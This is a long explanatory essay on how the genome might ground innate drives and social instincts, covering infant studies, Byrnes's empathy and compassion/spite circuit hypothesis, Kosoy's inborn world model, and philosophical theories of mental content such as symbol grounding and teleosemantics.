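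One area can also generate the cost function for another, as the mover detector does for the hand classifier. Marblestone and his colleagues cite Ullman's program as an example, and propose that development can schedule a sequence of objectives in anticipation of what the brain will need. A baby's visual system might first learn simple contrasts and then faces. Marblestone's later essay extends Ullman's example past gaze, adding that a baby who can tell where its carer is looking can attend to the same thing, which helps it learn to imitate and to understand other minds.

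This is a hypothesis about the brain in general, and there is little evidence for any particular timetable. The genome can control timing, since hormones help to open and close the chick's sensitive period for imprinting. But timing alone does not ensure that one stage of learning has succeeded before the next begins. If gaze learning began before a baby could find a face, mover events could not train it. It would be safer for success at one stage to trigger the next, though this would require a signal that the earlier stage had succeeded.

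### The argument that wanting requires inborn concepts

A hand classifier still starts with no concept of a hand. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that motivation could not work if the mind started with no concepts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* places them at the opposite end of the debate from radical empiricism. They think the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems and that typically contain inborn concepts.

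Their argument begins with David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". An animal can sense what is in front of it, but not what that thing is worth. One animal cares for an infant, another hunts it, a parasite lives on it and a passer-by walks round it. Even within a species, the same man is one woman's husband and another's father. No method of finding patterns in sensory input can extract a value that isn't there, so the animal's evolved machinery has to add it.

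A value has to apply to something, so natural selection can make an animal prefer to be far from snakes only by building in a way to recognise them. Tooby and colleagues call this an inborn, though skeletal, snake concept. It has to work with a measure of distance, a rule that being closer is worse, and some representation of whoever needs protecting, such as oneself or one's child.

They use the same reasoning to argue that there must be many such concepts. Choosing food and choosing friends require different standards, such as flavour and kindness, so a single inborn rule cannot supply both. They reach similar conclusions about mates, kin, predators, rivals and much else. They also doubt that children simply copy their values from other people, because children persistently pursue things for which adults punish them. Children in American cities often come to fear snakes and the dark, but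 rarely cars or stoves.

The first half of the argument is sound, and Turner and Byrnes would accept it, since both think the genome has to supply the basic rewards. Whether the second half conflicts with their view depends on how much a concept has to contain, and Tooby and colleagues think it can contain very little. They expect evolution to produce a "minimal sufficient specification", the least machinery that can recognise the right thing by some constant feature. For sexual attraction, they suggest that one reliable cue for telling males from females might be enough in principle. The brain could then learn a much richer picture from the examples the cue had sorted. This is very close to Cannell's proxy matching. An inborn snake concept of this kind would not count as a direct reference under Turner's test.

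They also use "innate" for whatever develops reliably in a species' normal environments, even if the genes don't encode all of it. The two sides' disagreement about snakes is therefore mostly about terminology.

The disagreement is more substantial for ideas such as "sexual rival" and "faithless cooperator". Tooby and colleagues infer that evolved machinery must pick out sexual rivals because jealousy requires it. But needing a detector doesn't provide a feature for it to detect, and sexual rivals have no characteristic look or sound. Their definition also allows the constant feature to be in how the brain represents a rival. In the earlier overlap calculation, this would mean that people's codes for "rival" share a large common component *c*. That is possible, but the argument from motivation gives no independent reason to expect it.

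Tooby and colleagues fairly complain that people who call a motive learned rarely specify which inborn values it came from and how. Tooby and colleagues compare this to a shell game. Byrnes admits that his example of authoritarian politics has this gap.

### What infants expect of people who share saliva

Developmental psychologists have looked for inborn concepts more directly, by testing infants. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) describes six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social beings. Spelke considers these systems automatic and unconscious, and places them between perception and explicit concepts. Susan Carey argued in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that such systems have real conceptual content, even though inborn perceptual mechanisms supply their input. Carey thinks later concepts, such as fractions, require much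 further construction.

In 2022, Ashley Thomas, Brandon Woo and colleagues reported an experiment on the social side of this knowledge. Babies aged eight to ten months watched a puppet interact with two friendly women. The puppet and one woman ate from the same piece of orange, while the puppet and the other woman passed a ball back and forth. The puppet then sat between the women and showed distress. The babies tended to look towards the woman who had shared the orange, which suggests that they expected her to respond.

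Sharing food differs from playing ball in many ways, so the researchers also compared two more similar actions. A woman put her finger in her own mouth and then in a puppet's mouth. With another puppet, she touched her own forehead and then the puppet's. When she later showed distress, young children tended to look towards the puppet that had shared her saliva. People mostly share saliva with family and partners, so sharing it is a reasonable cue to a close relationship.

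In *Cognitive Representations of Social Relationships and their Developmental Origins*, Thomas (2024) builds on findings of this sort to propose that humans have an intuitive theory of relationships. It rests on core knowledge, and people use it to recognise, among other things, whether a relationship exists. Thomas proposes that even infants sort relationships into three types. In communal sharing, people treat what they have as common, as families often do. In authority ranking, one person ranks above another. In equality matching, people keep things even, for example by taking turns. If the genome supplied these categories, an inborn drive for status could attach to an existing concept of rank.

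The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 30 commentaries on the theory in May 2026. *Relational models are too elaborate for basic social relationship reasoning* (Powell and Tompkins, 2026) objects that many simple interactions contain too little information to distinguish the three types. A woman who hands a child some bread, for instance, might be sharing, providing for a subordinate or taking her turn. *Relationships do not depend on prior knowledge, instead knowledge develops within relationships* (Aydin and Carpendale, 2026) rejects the claim of innate knowledge altogether and argues that infants come to understand relationships gradually, by taking part in them.

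Another commentary suggests that infants' understanding of other people's relationships might build on attachment, the inborn processes through which babies identify and bond with their carers. The genome would then have to specify much less. A baby could learn that the people who kiss it and share its spoon are also the people who come when it cries, then expect the same of a puppet. An eight-month-old has had plenty of time to learn this, having been awake for more than ten million seconds at the rate Byrnes estimates. The saliva experiment is good evidence that babies make the inference, but it doesn't show how they came to make it.

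### Separating concepts, cues and fast learning

An early ability could come from an inborn concept, an inborn cue or fast learning. The best test for fast learning is to remove the relevant experience. Yoichi Sugita did this in 2008 by raising monkeys for at least six months without letting them see a face. They still preferred pictures of faces to those of other objects, which learning from faces cannot explain. But in 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex, and looked more at hands than at faces. The two results on looking preference are hard to reconcile, but the second study strongly suggests that monkeys need to see faces to develop the cortical areas specialised for them.

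Raising human babies this way would be unethical, so experiments with infants more often try to separate concepts from cues. Infants can distinguish animals from vehicles and furniture, but they may only be noticing parts, since most animals have legs and most vehicles have wheels, rather than using a concept of an animal. An experimenter can test this with an object whose parts and behaviour conflict, such as a wheeled box that seems to chase things. If infants responded to the box's behaviour rather than its parts, that would be better evidence for a concept, although the behaviour could itself be a cue.

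The saliva study goes some way towards this, because sharing an orange and sharing a finger look quite different but led babies to similar expectations. But both involve contact with the mouth, so mouth contact alone could explain the results. It would help to show babies a close relationship without it.

Cook and Mineka's experiment on snakes and flowers is one of the cleanest designs, and an inborn cue is enough to explain its result. Together, these experiments make it very likely that inborn cues exist, but they do not prove that there are inborn social concepts.

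### Kosoy's coarse model of the world

In the discussion of Turner's essay, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed instead that the genome might supply a coarse model of the whole world, containing just enough to define whatever the reward depends on. For humans, it would include the concept of other humans. Learning could then add detail to this model but could not replace it.

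Kosoy expresses this using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent in a world it cannot fully see. The process specifies the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the observations it can receive, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state and observation. Kosoy leaves some of these probabilities to be learned.

Let *S*₀ be the set of states in the inborn model and *S* the set of states in the model the person eventually learns. Every learned state *s* is a more detailed version of one inborn state, π(*s*), and the reward is

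*R*(*s*) = *r*(π(*s*)).

Suppose the inborn model distinguishes between a person who is well and a person who is hurt. "My aunt has broken her wrist" and "the plumber has burnt his hand" are both detailed versions of "a person is hurt", so they produce the same basic reward or penalty. If someone later learns that aunts are made of cells, a description of the aunt's cells still corresponds to the same inborn state. Kosoy's proposal would explain how people keep their values when their picture of the world changes this much, which Turner had wondered about.

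On this proposal, the relevant concepts are inborn rather than formed after birth, which avoids the address problem because they could have fixed addresses from the start. But the brain would still have to calculate π. When someone hears about the broken wrist over the phone, the learned idea has to activate the inborn one. Although a mathematician can simply define that link, a brain has to build it, presumably with something like a predictor. The predictor would need examples in which some cue had already activated "a person is hurt".

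Kosoy's earlier essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* helps explain why cues matter even in the abstract theory. In one example, Alice in Dominica donates to a malaria charity and never sees the person she saves, so her goal cannot be a function of her perceptions alone. But an agent cannot learn to pursue a goal that depends on something completely undetectable. If one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other 0, and nothing the agent can ever observe depends on which is which, no amount of experience would help it choose. Kosoy therefore restricts rewards to differences that have observable consequences, and proves that some experiment can then estimate the reward correctly on average.

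When another participant asked for evidence that brains contain such a model, Kosoy gave mainly theoretical reasons. Kosoy argued that a simple mathematical theory of agency should explain how agents can have goals about the world, and this was the best candidate Kosoy knew. The reply was that a brain might learn to behave as the theory describes without its genes specifying the theory. Kosoy's argument is a reason to take the design seriously, but it is weak evidence of what evolution did.

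Under the proposal, reward can depend on distinctions in the inborn model, but not on those that only learning adds. If the inborn model contained only "agent", it could not distinguish an admiring LeCun from a wincing one. Marblestone's shame would need an inborn state closer to "someone thinks badly of me". LeCun, the podcast and energy-based models would then be learned details. The difficulty would be finding a cue that could activate that state in a child who had not yet learned to judge other people's opinions.

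An inborn concept of kin would have similar limits if it depended on the two childhood cues that Lieberman and colleagues studied. Someone who discovers a half-brother through a DNA test at 40 would believe they were related without having had either cue, so any warmth or sexual aversion towards him would have to come through learned connections.

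## How innate drives could respond to what other people feel

Byrnes feels hurt when Rita's remark implies that he is stupid, even though his senses detect nothing that an inborn circuit could treat as an insult. She could convey the same opinion by patiently explaining something he already knows, or by leaving him off an email. Her raised eyebrow could mean that she despises him or that he has impressed her. An inborn circuit could detect a spider by its skittering or food by its calories, but a low opinion has no look, sound or smell of its own.

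Byrnes posted a hypothesis about this problem in 2024 and revised it in May 2026, in the third preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It relies on people having detailed information about their own feelings. If the cortex uses some of the same learned concepts for "I am tense" and "Zoe is tense", a circuit can find those concepts while the person is tense and use them later when the person is thinking about Zoe.

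### From one's own feelings to Zoe's

The cortex sorts bodily sensations into learned concepts such as tension, pleasure and pain. Byrnes proposes a predictor that receives signals from these concepts and is trained to predict the body's actual state. For tension, that state might be physiological arousal, the raised heart rate and alertness that come with excitement or stress. The predictor learns that people who feel tense are usually aroused, and so picks out the concept of tension from many unlabelled ones. Its output goes to a fixed place in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

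This predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to their own body. In the May 2026 revision, Byrnes uses it as his example of a variable learning rate instead of the daydream about Taylor Swift. He thinks he described the daydream example poorly, but he still believes the brain has to deal with the problem.

Now suppose Zoe walks in looking tense. On Byrnes's account, this happens within a fraction of a second:

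1. An inborn detector responds to Zoe's face, walk or voice and switches on a signal in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes first called this the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species. Since April 2026 he has called it the "social attention reflex", because it is fast and involuntary, like a startle.
2. The flag directs attention to Zoe and briefly suppresses attention to the person's own body. The concepts for feelings no longer have to match what the body is doing, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of the current thought. That thought is about Zoe, and her expression activates the concept of tension.
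3. The predictor responds to the concept much as it would if the person were tense.
4. A gate lets this output through only while the flag is on, so innate circuits can treat it as information about somebody else.

The flag has a predictor of its own, so thinking about Zoe can switch it on when she is in another city.

Another person's smile can activate the concept of being pleased because people notice their own expressions. Someone who often smiles when pleased learns to associate the two, so seeing another person smile can then bring the concept to mind. Byrnes compares this to juggling. "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts, but they share the concept of juggling, which is why we use the same word for both.

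Thinking about another person can activate concepts that the brain learned from its own feelings, and a predictor trained on those feelings then responds. Byrnes calls the resulting signal a transient empathetic simulation.

A transient empathetic simulation is much less than ordinary empathy. The psychologist Dan Batson, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness, and argues that it makes people want to help for the other person's sake. The simulation includes no such wish and could equally lead to gloating. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes adds that ordinary empathy often takes effort and at least a second or two. He suggests that it occurs when the predictor's output is strong and lasts long enough for innate circuits to defer to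 it, so that the person comes to share the feeling.

The gate is there because the cortex also activates concepts of feelings when people remember last week or plan tomorrow. Without some way to distinguish these thoughts from thoughts about what another person feels, remembering your own toothache could trigger the same reaction as somebody else's toothache. Byrnes now calls his earlier answer, in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* (2024), wrong.

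### Why learning doesn't erase the response

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain that has learned how bad its own pain is will partly apply that lesson to similar situations, including other people's pain. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that people can have quite different opinions of tofu and feta, although the two have a lot in common, because the brain learns to react differently to similar things when their consequences differ.

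Under the learning rule for predictors, a child could begin responding to another person's pain after a single painful experience of their own. In a simple example, the child's predictor has one context line for "punched in the stomach", one for "me" and one for "him", with a learning rate of 0.5. One blow to the child's own stomach raises the first two weights from 0 to 0.5, so the output for "I am being punched" becomes 1. When the child then sees a boy being punched, the output is 0.5, all of it from the "punched in the stomach" line.

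But nothing has hit the child. If the supervisor sends 0, the weight on "punched" drops to 0.25 and the weight on "him" drops to −0.25. The next time the boy is punched, the output is

0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

One observation has removed the response. Under Byrnes's hypothesis, this would not happen because the predictor stops learning whenever the person is not attending to their own body. The weights therefore stay at 0.5, and the child keeps reacting to other people's stomachs.

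### A friend's pain and a rival's success

So far the Steering Subsystem has a signal for how somebody seems to feel. To turn this into a motive, Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" with two more inputs. One records whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. The other is the burst of physiological arousal that occurs on noticing them, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives the circuit as a diagram, but a product captures its main features:

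*R* = *g* × *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *R* is the reward, *g* is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, and *a* is arousal. The friend-or-enemy value *f* runs from −1 (a bitter enemy) to 1 (a close friend), and *p* runs from −1 (the other person seems to be suffering) to 1 (they seem delighted).

Suppose a friend burns her hand, with *a* = 0.5, *f* = 0.8 and *p* = −1. Then

*R* = 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4.

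Seeing her in pain is unpleasant. Now suppose a rival wins a prize, with *a* = 0.5, *f* = −0.8 and *p* = 1. Then

*R* = 1 × 0.5 × (−0.8) × 1 = −0.4.

The two experiences are equally unpleasant, but different events would relieve them. The first improves if the friend's hand stops hurting, and the second if the rival stops being happy. If the judges withdraw the prize and leave the rival miserable, *R* rises to 0.4.

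Byrnes thinks crossing from friend to enemy changes more than the sign. He expects two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and affect behaviour differently, as with hunger and fullness. He says much less about how the brain sets *f*. Someone who keeps bringing you good food probably drifts towards "friend", but he thinks most of the calculation depends on other social instincts, which he has not worked out.

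A friend's success is harder to explain. If *f* and *p* are both positive, it should feel pleasant. But a commenter on Byrnes's follow-up post *Social drives 1* (2025) cited a 1988 study by Tesser and colleagues, which concluded that when someone outperforms you at something you care about, the threat is greater the closer you are to them. Byrnes replied that envy may not be a social instinct. If Sally has a juice box, she reminds you of the juice you can't have, much as an empty shelf in a shop would. Since Sally causes an unpleasant feeling, she moves towards "enemy".

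The commenter also asked about compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes answered that *f* depends on which aspect of a person you are thinking about, and can flip within a second or two. For example, someone who says that Genghis Khan was a monster but a talented leader may switch from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend mid-sentence.

Both answers are plausible, but they make the hypothesis hard to test. If nobody can measure *f* except through the reaction it is supposed to explain, almost any reaction will fit some value of *f*. The same commenter said Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes said he was aware of the danger and that much of his reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

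### How the same circuit could make people want to be liked

The circuit responds to how Zoe feels, whereas reacting to Rita's insult seems to require a signal for how Rita feels *about him*. Byrnes argues that no extra signal is necessary, because the circuit is most active when the other person is very likely thinking about you. The brainstem probably has a detector for eye contact, the face detector responds when somebody turns towards you, and a voice saying "hey" can also turn on the flag. Most of the rewards and penalties therefore come from feelings about you, and the brain learns to want people to feel good when they think about you.

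Byrnes used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks arousal matters more, so people want approval from anyone whose reactions seem high-stakes, including a boss they only mildly like. For example, his nine-year-old son works hard to make his parents laugh, but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

This could explain Marblestone's shame. When he imagines LeCun, the flag's predictor switches the flag on, and LeCun's importance raises *a*. The imagined wince activates a concept of displeasure, so *p* is negative. If he imagined LeCun looking impressed instead, *p* would be positive.

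Rita's case is harder for the formula to handle. People who look down on others sometimes enjoy it. If she is smirking, *p* is positive, and as long as he regards her as a friend, the formula gives him a small reward for being insulted. The sign is correct only if the remark has already made him see her as an enemy, and then something other than this circuit must have recognised the remark as hostile. The circuit would also give the same output whether Rita was upset with him or upset about a missed train while talking to him, at least until his learned concepts separated the two.

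### Sympathy and approval

*Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's effects by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and by whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

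These are four sets of occasions on which one circuit produces rewards, so they don't need four separate mechanisms.

Sympathy reward makes people want to relieve a friend's suffering, but they can also escape the penalty without helping. They can stop thinking about the friend, persuade themselves that the friend is fine, or find a reason to see the friend as an enemy or as unimportant. The flag may also fail to come on, for example if they see a person as a kind of machine. Byrnes therefore thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. His suggestions include anxiety, which pulls attention back to the problem, and approval reward, since it is pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate.

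The flag can also come on for the wrong things, as when people worry about the welfare of teddy bears. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) observes that hardly anyone feels for bacteria but people disagree about flies. On this account, they disagree partly because the inborn detectors respond to simple features such as faces and soft touch, and learning then extends the response differently in different people.

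In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow social norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because they care what the seventeen-year-olds think of them. People can also reward themselves by imagining how they look to somebody they admire, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. The imagined observer can be a cartoon character, so a good deed can feel good even if nobody finds out about it. He explains guilt over a secret in a similar way, saying that part of the brain still reacts as though someone might discover it.

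One reader doubted that this explains why people punish others for breaking norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar shows you value honesty only if people already understand punishment that way, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed and proposed that punishment began with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister's preference for sushi could stop her from getting it, Alice gets angry. Everyone learns that anger signals disapproval, and can then use it to show what they value. Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how the conflict makes Alice see her sister as an enemy.

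### Cannell's alternative: visible signs of emotion

Cannell thinks the information comes from outside. On his account, evolution gave people involuntary signs of emotion, such as facial expressions, gaze, tone of voice, blink rate and pupil size, along with inborn detectors for those signs. This lets one person's older brain regions communicate directly with another's, and the detectors help connect innate circuits to the learned concept of what someone else is feeling. This is proxy matching again, and *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell's essay on building altruistic AI, treats it as the way evolution produced altruism.

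People show outward signs of what they feel. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026), in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, describe emotional expressions as patterns that include facial and body movements, vocal sounds, gaze and gestures, which is close to Cannell's list. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Byrnes also counts laughing, disgust reactions and genuine smiles as innate behaviours, but argues that people learn concepts such as anger the way they learn any other concept.

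Cannell and Byrnes disagree about where the training signal comes from. Cannell thinks an inborn detector responds to Zoe's smile and labels her as happy. Byrnes thinks the label comes from the observer's own past pleasure, and that the smile is one learned clue among many.

Byrnes objects that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and that nobody seems to react instinctively to the fleeting expressions most of us fail to notice. If these expressions set off an inborn reaction many times a day, we should have learned to spot them as well as we spot a ball flying towards us. These are fair points against faces being essential, but a blind child can still hear a sob, and Cannell's list includes tone of voice. Context is also a problem for a simple detector. *Faces and Situational Agency* collects experiments in which people read identical faces as different emotions in different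 situations. However, a proxy only has to be right fairly often, and a predictor trained on it could learn to use the context.

People with Moebius syndrome are a difficult case for Byrnes's account. They are born with paralysed faces, so they can't learn what a smile means by noticing themselves smile. Yet in a study by Calder and colleagues (2000), they recognised facial emotions about as well as other people. They could have learned what expressions mean in other ways, such as by hearing people describe how they feel, but the result suggests that feeling one's own face move is not essential.

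The two accounts are compatible. A baby could respond to a scream from birth and later learn, through its own feelings, to understand a politely worded insult. Cannell's account alone doesn't explain the insult as easily, because Rita can keep her face and voice pleasant while delivering it.

### Evidence from rodents

Studies of mice support the idea that the hypothalamus contains social drives. In a 2023 paper cited by Byrnes, Liu and colleagues from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard treat company as a need that rises and falls like hunger. They found one group of hypothalamic neurons that becomes active when a mouse is isolated and another that becomes active when it rejoins other mice. Touch was necessary to satisfy the need. This is good evidence for inborn circuits that respond to the presence of others, but it doesn't suggest that they respond to what another mouse feels. Because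 touch is a fixed bodily signal, these circuits don't have to identify a learned concept.

Rats show behavior closer to compassion. Byrnes mentions a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only if the two were on friendly terms. In a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. Byrnes concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result. Rats may squeak in a particular way when happy, and other rats may simply find that squeak rewarding. He also knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike.

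The neurons for friend and enemy are still hypothetical. Byrnes supposes they are among the hundreds of small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that researchers have not yet studied.

### Evidence from people

Tania Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned 16 women while either they or their partners received a painful shock to the hand, and found that parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex became active in both cases. The women could not see their partner's face, but a coloured signal showed whose turn it was. This fits Byrnes's account better than Cannell's, because a colour that the women had only just learned to interpret was enough to produce the response.

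In 2006, Singer and colleagues had people play a money game with actors who behaved fairly or unfairly, then watch the actors receive shocks. In men, the pain-related brain response was weaker when an unfair player was hurt, and areas associated with reward became more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. This looks very much like a response that changes sign when the other person is an enemy rather than a friend. But the women did not show the same pattern, and Byrnes's hypothesis gives no obvious reason for a difference.

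Activity in the same region does not prove that the same neurons are involved. Krishnan and colleagues (2016) looked at finer patterns of activity and found one that tracked people's own pain but not their response to pictures of other people's injuries, and another that did the reverse. Byrnes's proposal requires only partial overlap, but there may be less of it than the earlier scans suggested. Ordinary scanners also can't easily detect activity in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects the important steps to occur, and they are too slow to isolate a signal that lasts a fraction of a second.

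Even if the overlap is real, experience could have produced it. Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), argues that people learn to match other people's emotions with their own, for instance by feeling an emotion at the same time as someone else. In an experiment reported by USC Dornsife, people came to care more about a person whose happiness had been paired with rewards for themselves. The effect was small but lasted after the rewards stopped. Byrnes also thinks these links are learned, so neither the argument nor the experiment contradicts him. But they show that learning might explain much of fellow feeling without the flag or the gate.

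### What could show that the hypothesis is wrong

Byrnes is most confident about the predictors and the inborn detectors, including those that detect people. These parts have the least to do with other people's feelings. He feels "pretty good" about transient empathetic simulations and the control of attention. The circuit for compassion and spite is much more speculative, as is everything he derives from it, and he expects the circuit to be oversimplified at best.

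The hypothesis does have consequences that researchers could check:

- **Attention to one's own body should lapse when another person appears.** Baltazar and colleagues (2014) found something close to the opposite. Adults judged the strength of their own bodily reactions to emotional pictures more accurately after seeing a face that looked straight at them. Byrnes's lapse is so brief that it could have ended by then, so a proper test would need to measure the first few hundred milliseconds.
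- **Social instincts should respond directly only to feelings.** If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can do nothing with that information, because it has no signal for saxophones. An inborn reaction to what someone else sees or believes, with no feeling involved, would count against the hypothesis.
- **Nobody should feel friendly and hostile towards the same person at the same instant.** A commenter suggested recording the muscles of the brow and cheek while prompts alternate between a rival's good and bad qualities. Strong activity in both at once would be evidence against Byrnes.
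- **People with weak arousal responses should care more about status relative to compassion.** Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room may still react to eye contact, so the circuit would fire mainly when others are thinking about them. Byrnes has not checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments like the one on facial muscles could settle much. Two expressions might only appear simultaneous, and a participant told to think about a rival might be remembering an embarrassment from school. He says he could explain either result of most such experiments. A favourable result would therefore give the hypothesis little support.

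Tracing neurons would be more informative. Byrnes suggests finding an inborn detector for faces or other signs of one's own species, then studying each cell group it sends signals to. One of those groups should receive several kinds of social cue and signals from a predictor, and should affect attention to the body. He thinks a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is possible within years. If it contained no such group, he would have to give up the idea of the flag, at least for mice, and find another way for the brain to distinguish someone else's pain from a memory of its own pain.

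## What innate states are about: symbol grounding and teleosemantics

Byrnes hypothesizes that a signal in the hypothalamus rises and falls with what Zoe seems to feel. We would naturally say that the signal is about Zoe's feelings, just as hunger is about food and a gosling's attachment is about its mother. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. They have argued for decades over what gives a physical state content, and their theories lead to different answers even for very simple animals.

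A gosling can imprint on a boot if the boot is the large moving thing nearby soon after it hatches. When the boot first moved past, it activated an inborn detector in the gosling's brain. A separate, learned state now becomes active whenever the gosling sees the boot, and makes the gosling follow it. This learned state could be about the gosling's mother, the boot, or any large moving thing. The gosling is making a mistake if the state is about its mother, but has only been unlucky if the state is about the boot.

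### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unfamiliar characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers sometimes do, but a person with no first language never could. Harnad thinks a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the person with no first language. Its symbols have meaning only for the people who read its output.

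Harnad's argument resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which Searle imagines answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters, without understanding a word. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's argument applies to neural networks as well as to programs that follow symbolic rules, while Harnad's applies only to the symbolic programs. Harnad also thinks his problem can be solved.

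Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. An animal first forms iconic representations, which are copies of sensory patterns, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina. These allow it to tell two horses apart. To recognise something as a horse, it also needs a categorical representation, a filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" can then name whatever has those features. If "stripes" is connected to the senses in the same way, "zebra" can mean "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn the filters from examples and feedback about their names.

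He adds that some filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have anticipated every category people would need. Turner uses a similar premise 32 years later.

The gosling has a learned filter of this sort, which separates its boot from other things. Harnad thinks the connection between a filter and its object is simply causal, but that the filter must first combine with others into something like a sentence, such as "the boot is wet", before it means anything. By that standard, neither the gosling's state nor a monkey's alarm call is about anything. The standard is very demanding, perhaps because Harnad was trying to explain language. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes that he set out to explain how symbols connect to physical things, not aboutness in general.

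### Byrnes's problem runs the other way

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses Harnad's term for a different problem, which is how an inborn reaction becomes linked to the right learned concept. These learned concepts are Byrnes's "symbols". They already have the connection to the senses that Harnad was looking for, because the brain built them from sensory input.

Suppose you can't read Chinese and have to put a sticker beside the word for "mother" in someone else's Chinese dictionary. Every entry means something to the owner, but that doesn't help you find the right page. You could watch which page she opens whenever her mother visits and put the sticker there, which would mark the right word without you learning any Chinese. A predictor works in roughly this way.

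A brain could solve either problem without the other. A goose might have a detailed concept of another goose but no inborn reaction attached to it. Or a gene might connect an inborn reaction to a cell in a fixed place, whatever that cell came to represent.

When a gosling imprints on a boot, its innate tendency to follow becomes linked to a learned state. Whether that is the right state depends on what the state is supposed to be about.

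### Why causes are not enough

The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it:

*R represents C if and only if Cs cause R.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with this. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. Since paper has now caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents "cat or crumpled paper", so the person was right. Whatever causes the state becomes part of its content, which leaves no room for mistakes. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents with an "or" in them. Likewise, if the gosling runs to an upturned bucket at dusk, the theory implies that its state was about boots or buckets all along.

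The theory also fails when the thing a thought is about is absent. If talk about a friend's childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat, your thought is about the cat, not the talk that caused it.

Teleosemantics tries to use biological function to separate the causes that matter from the rest. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why organs of that kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and teleosemantic theories treat a mistaken state as the same kind of failure to perform a function. Saying what a heart is "supposed" to do only describes its history, so calling the gosling's state mistaken doesn't imply that the gosling has done anything morally wrong.

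### Dretske: content from learning

Fred Dretske starts from information. A state R indicates a condition C if, in the local circumstances, R never occurs without C:

P(C | R) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if squirrels began to ring doorbells too. A state cannot indicate something falsely, so Dretske says that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argues that learning can provide that function by giving an indicator control over some movement because of what it indicates. The state is then wrong if it later occurs without the thing it used to indicate.

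While the gosling was imprinting, a certain pattern of visual activity indicated the boot, and learning gave that pattern control over following. On Dretske's theory, the learned state is therefore about the boot, and the gosling makes a mistake when it runs to the bucket. A gosling that hatched beside its mother has a state about her instead. This result is appealing because the content matches what each bird learned. But Dretske was thinking of conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour, and a gosling may gain nothing from following a boot.

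The theory also has trouble explaining why the state is about the boot rather than the light coming from it. Dretske's own example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull it down towards magnetic north, away from water containing oxygen, which harms it. If a bar magnet draws it upwards, it dies. Its magnets might have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water was, or they might have correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field.

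In 1986, Dretske answered that an animal can represent the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearer signals would then cover every way. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. If Byrnes's model of imprinting is right, a gosling's list is complete when the bird is 16 hours old. By 1988, Dretske required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour, not for content in general. This allows inborn states to have content but brings back the question of how they can be about distant things.

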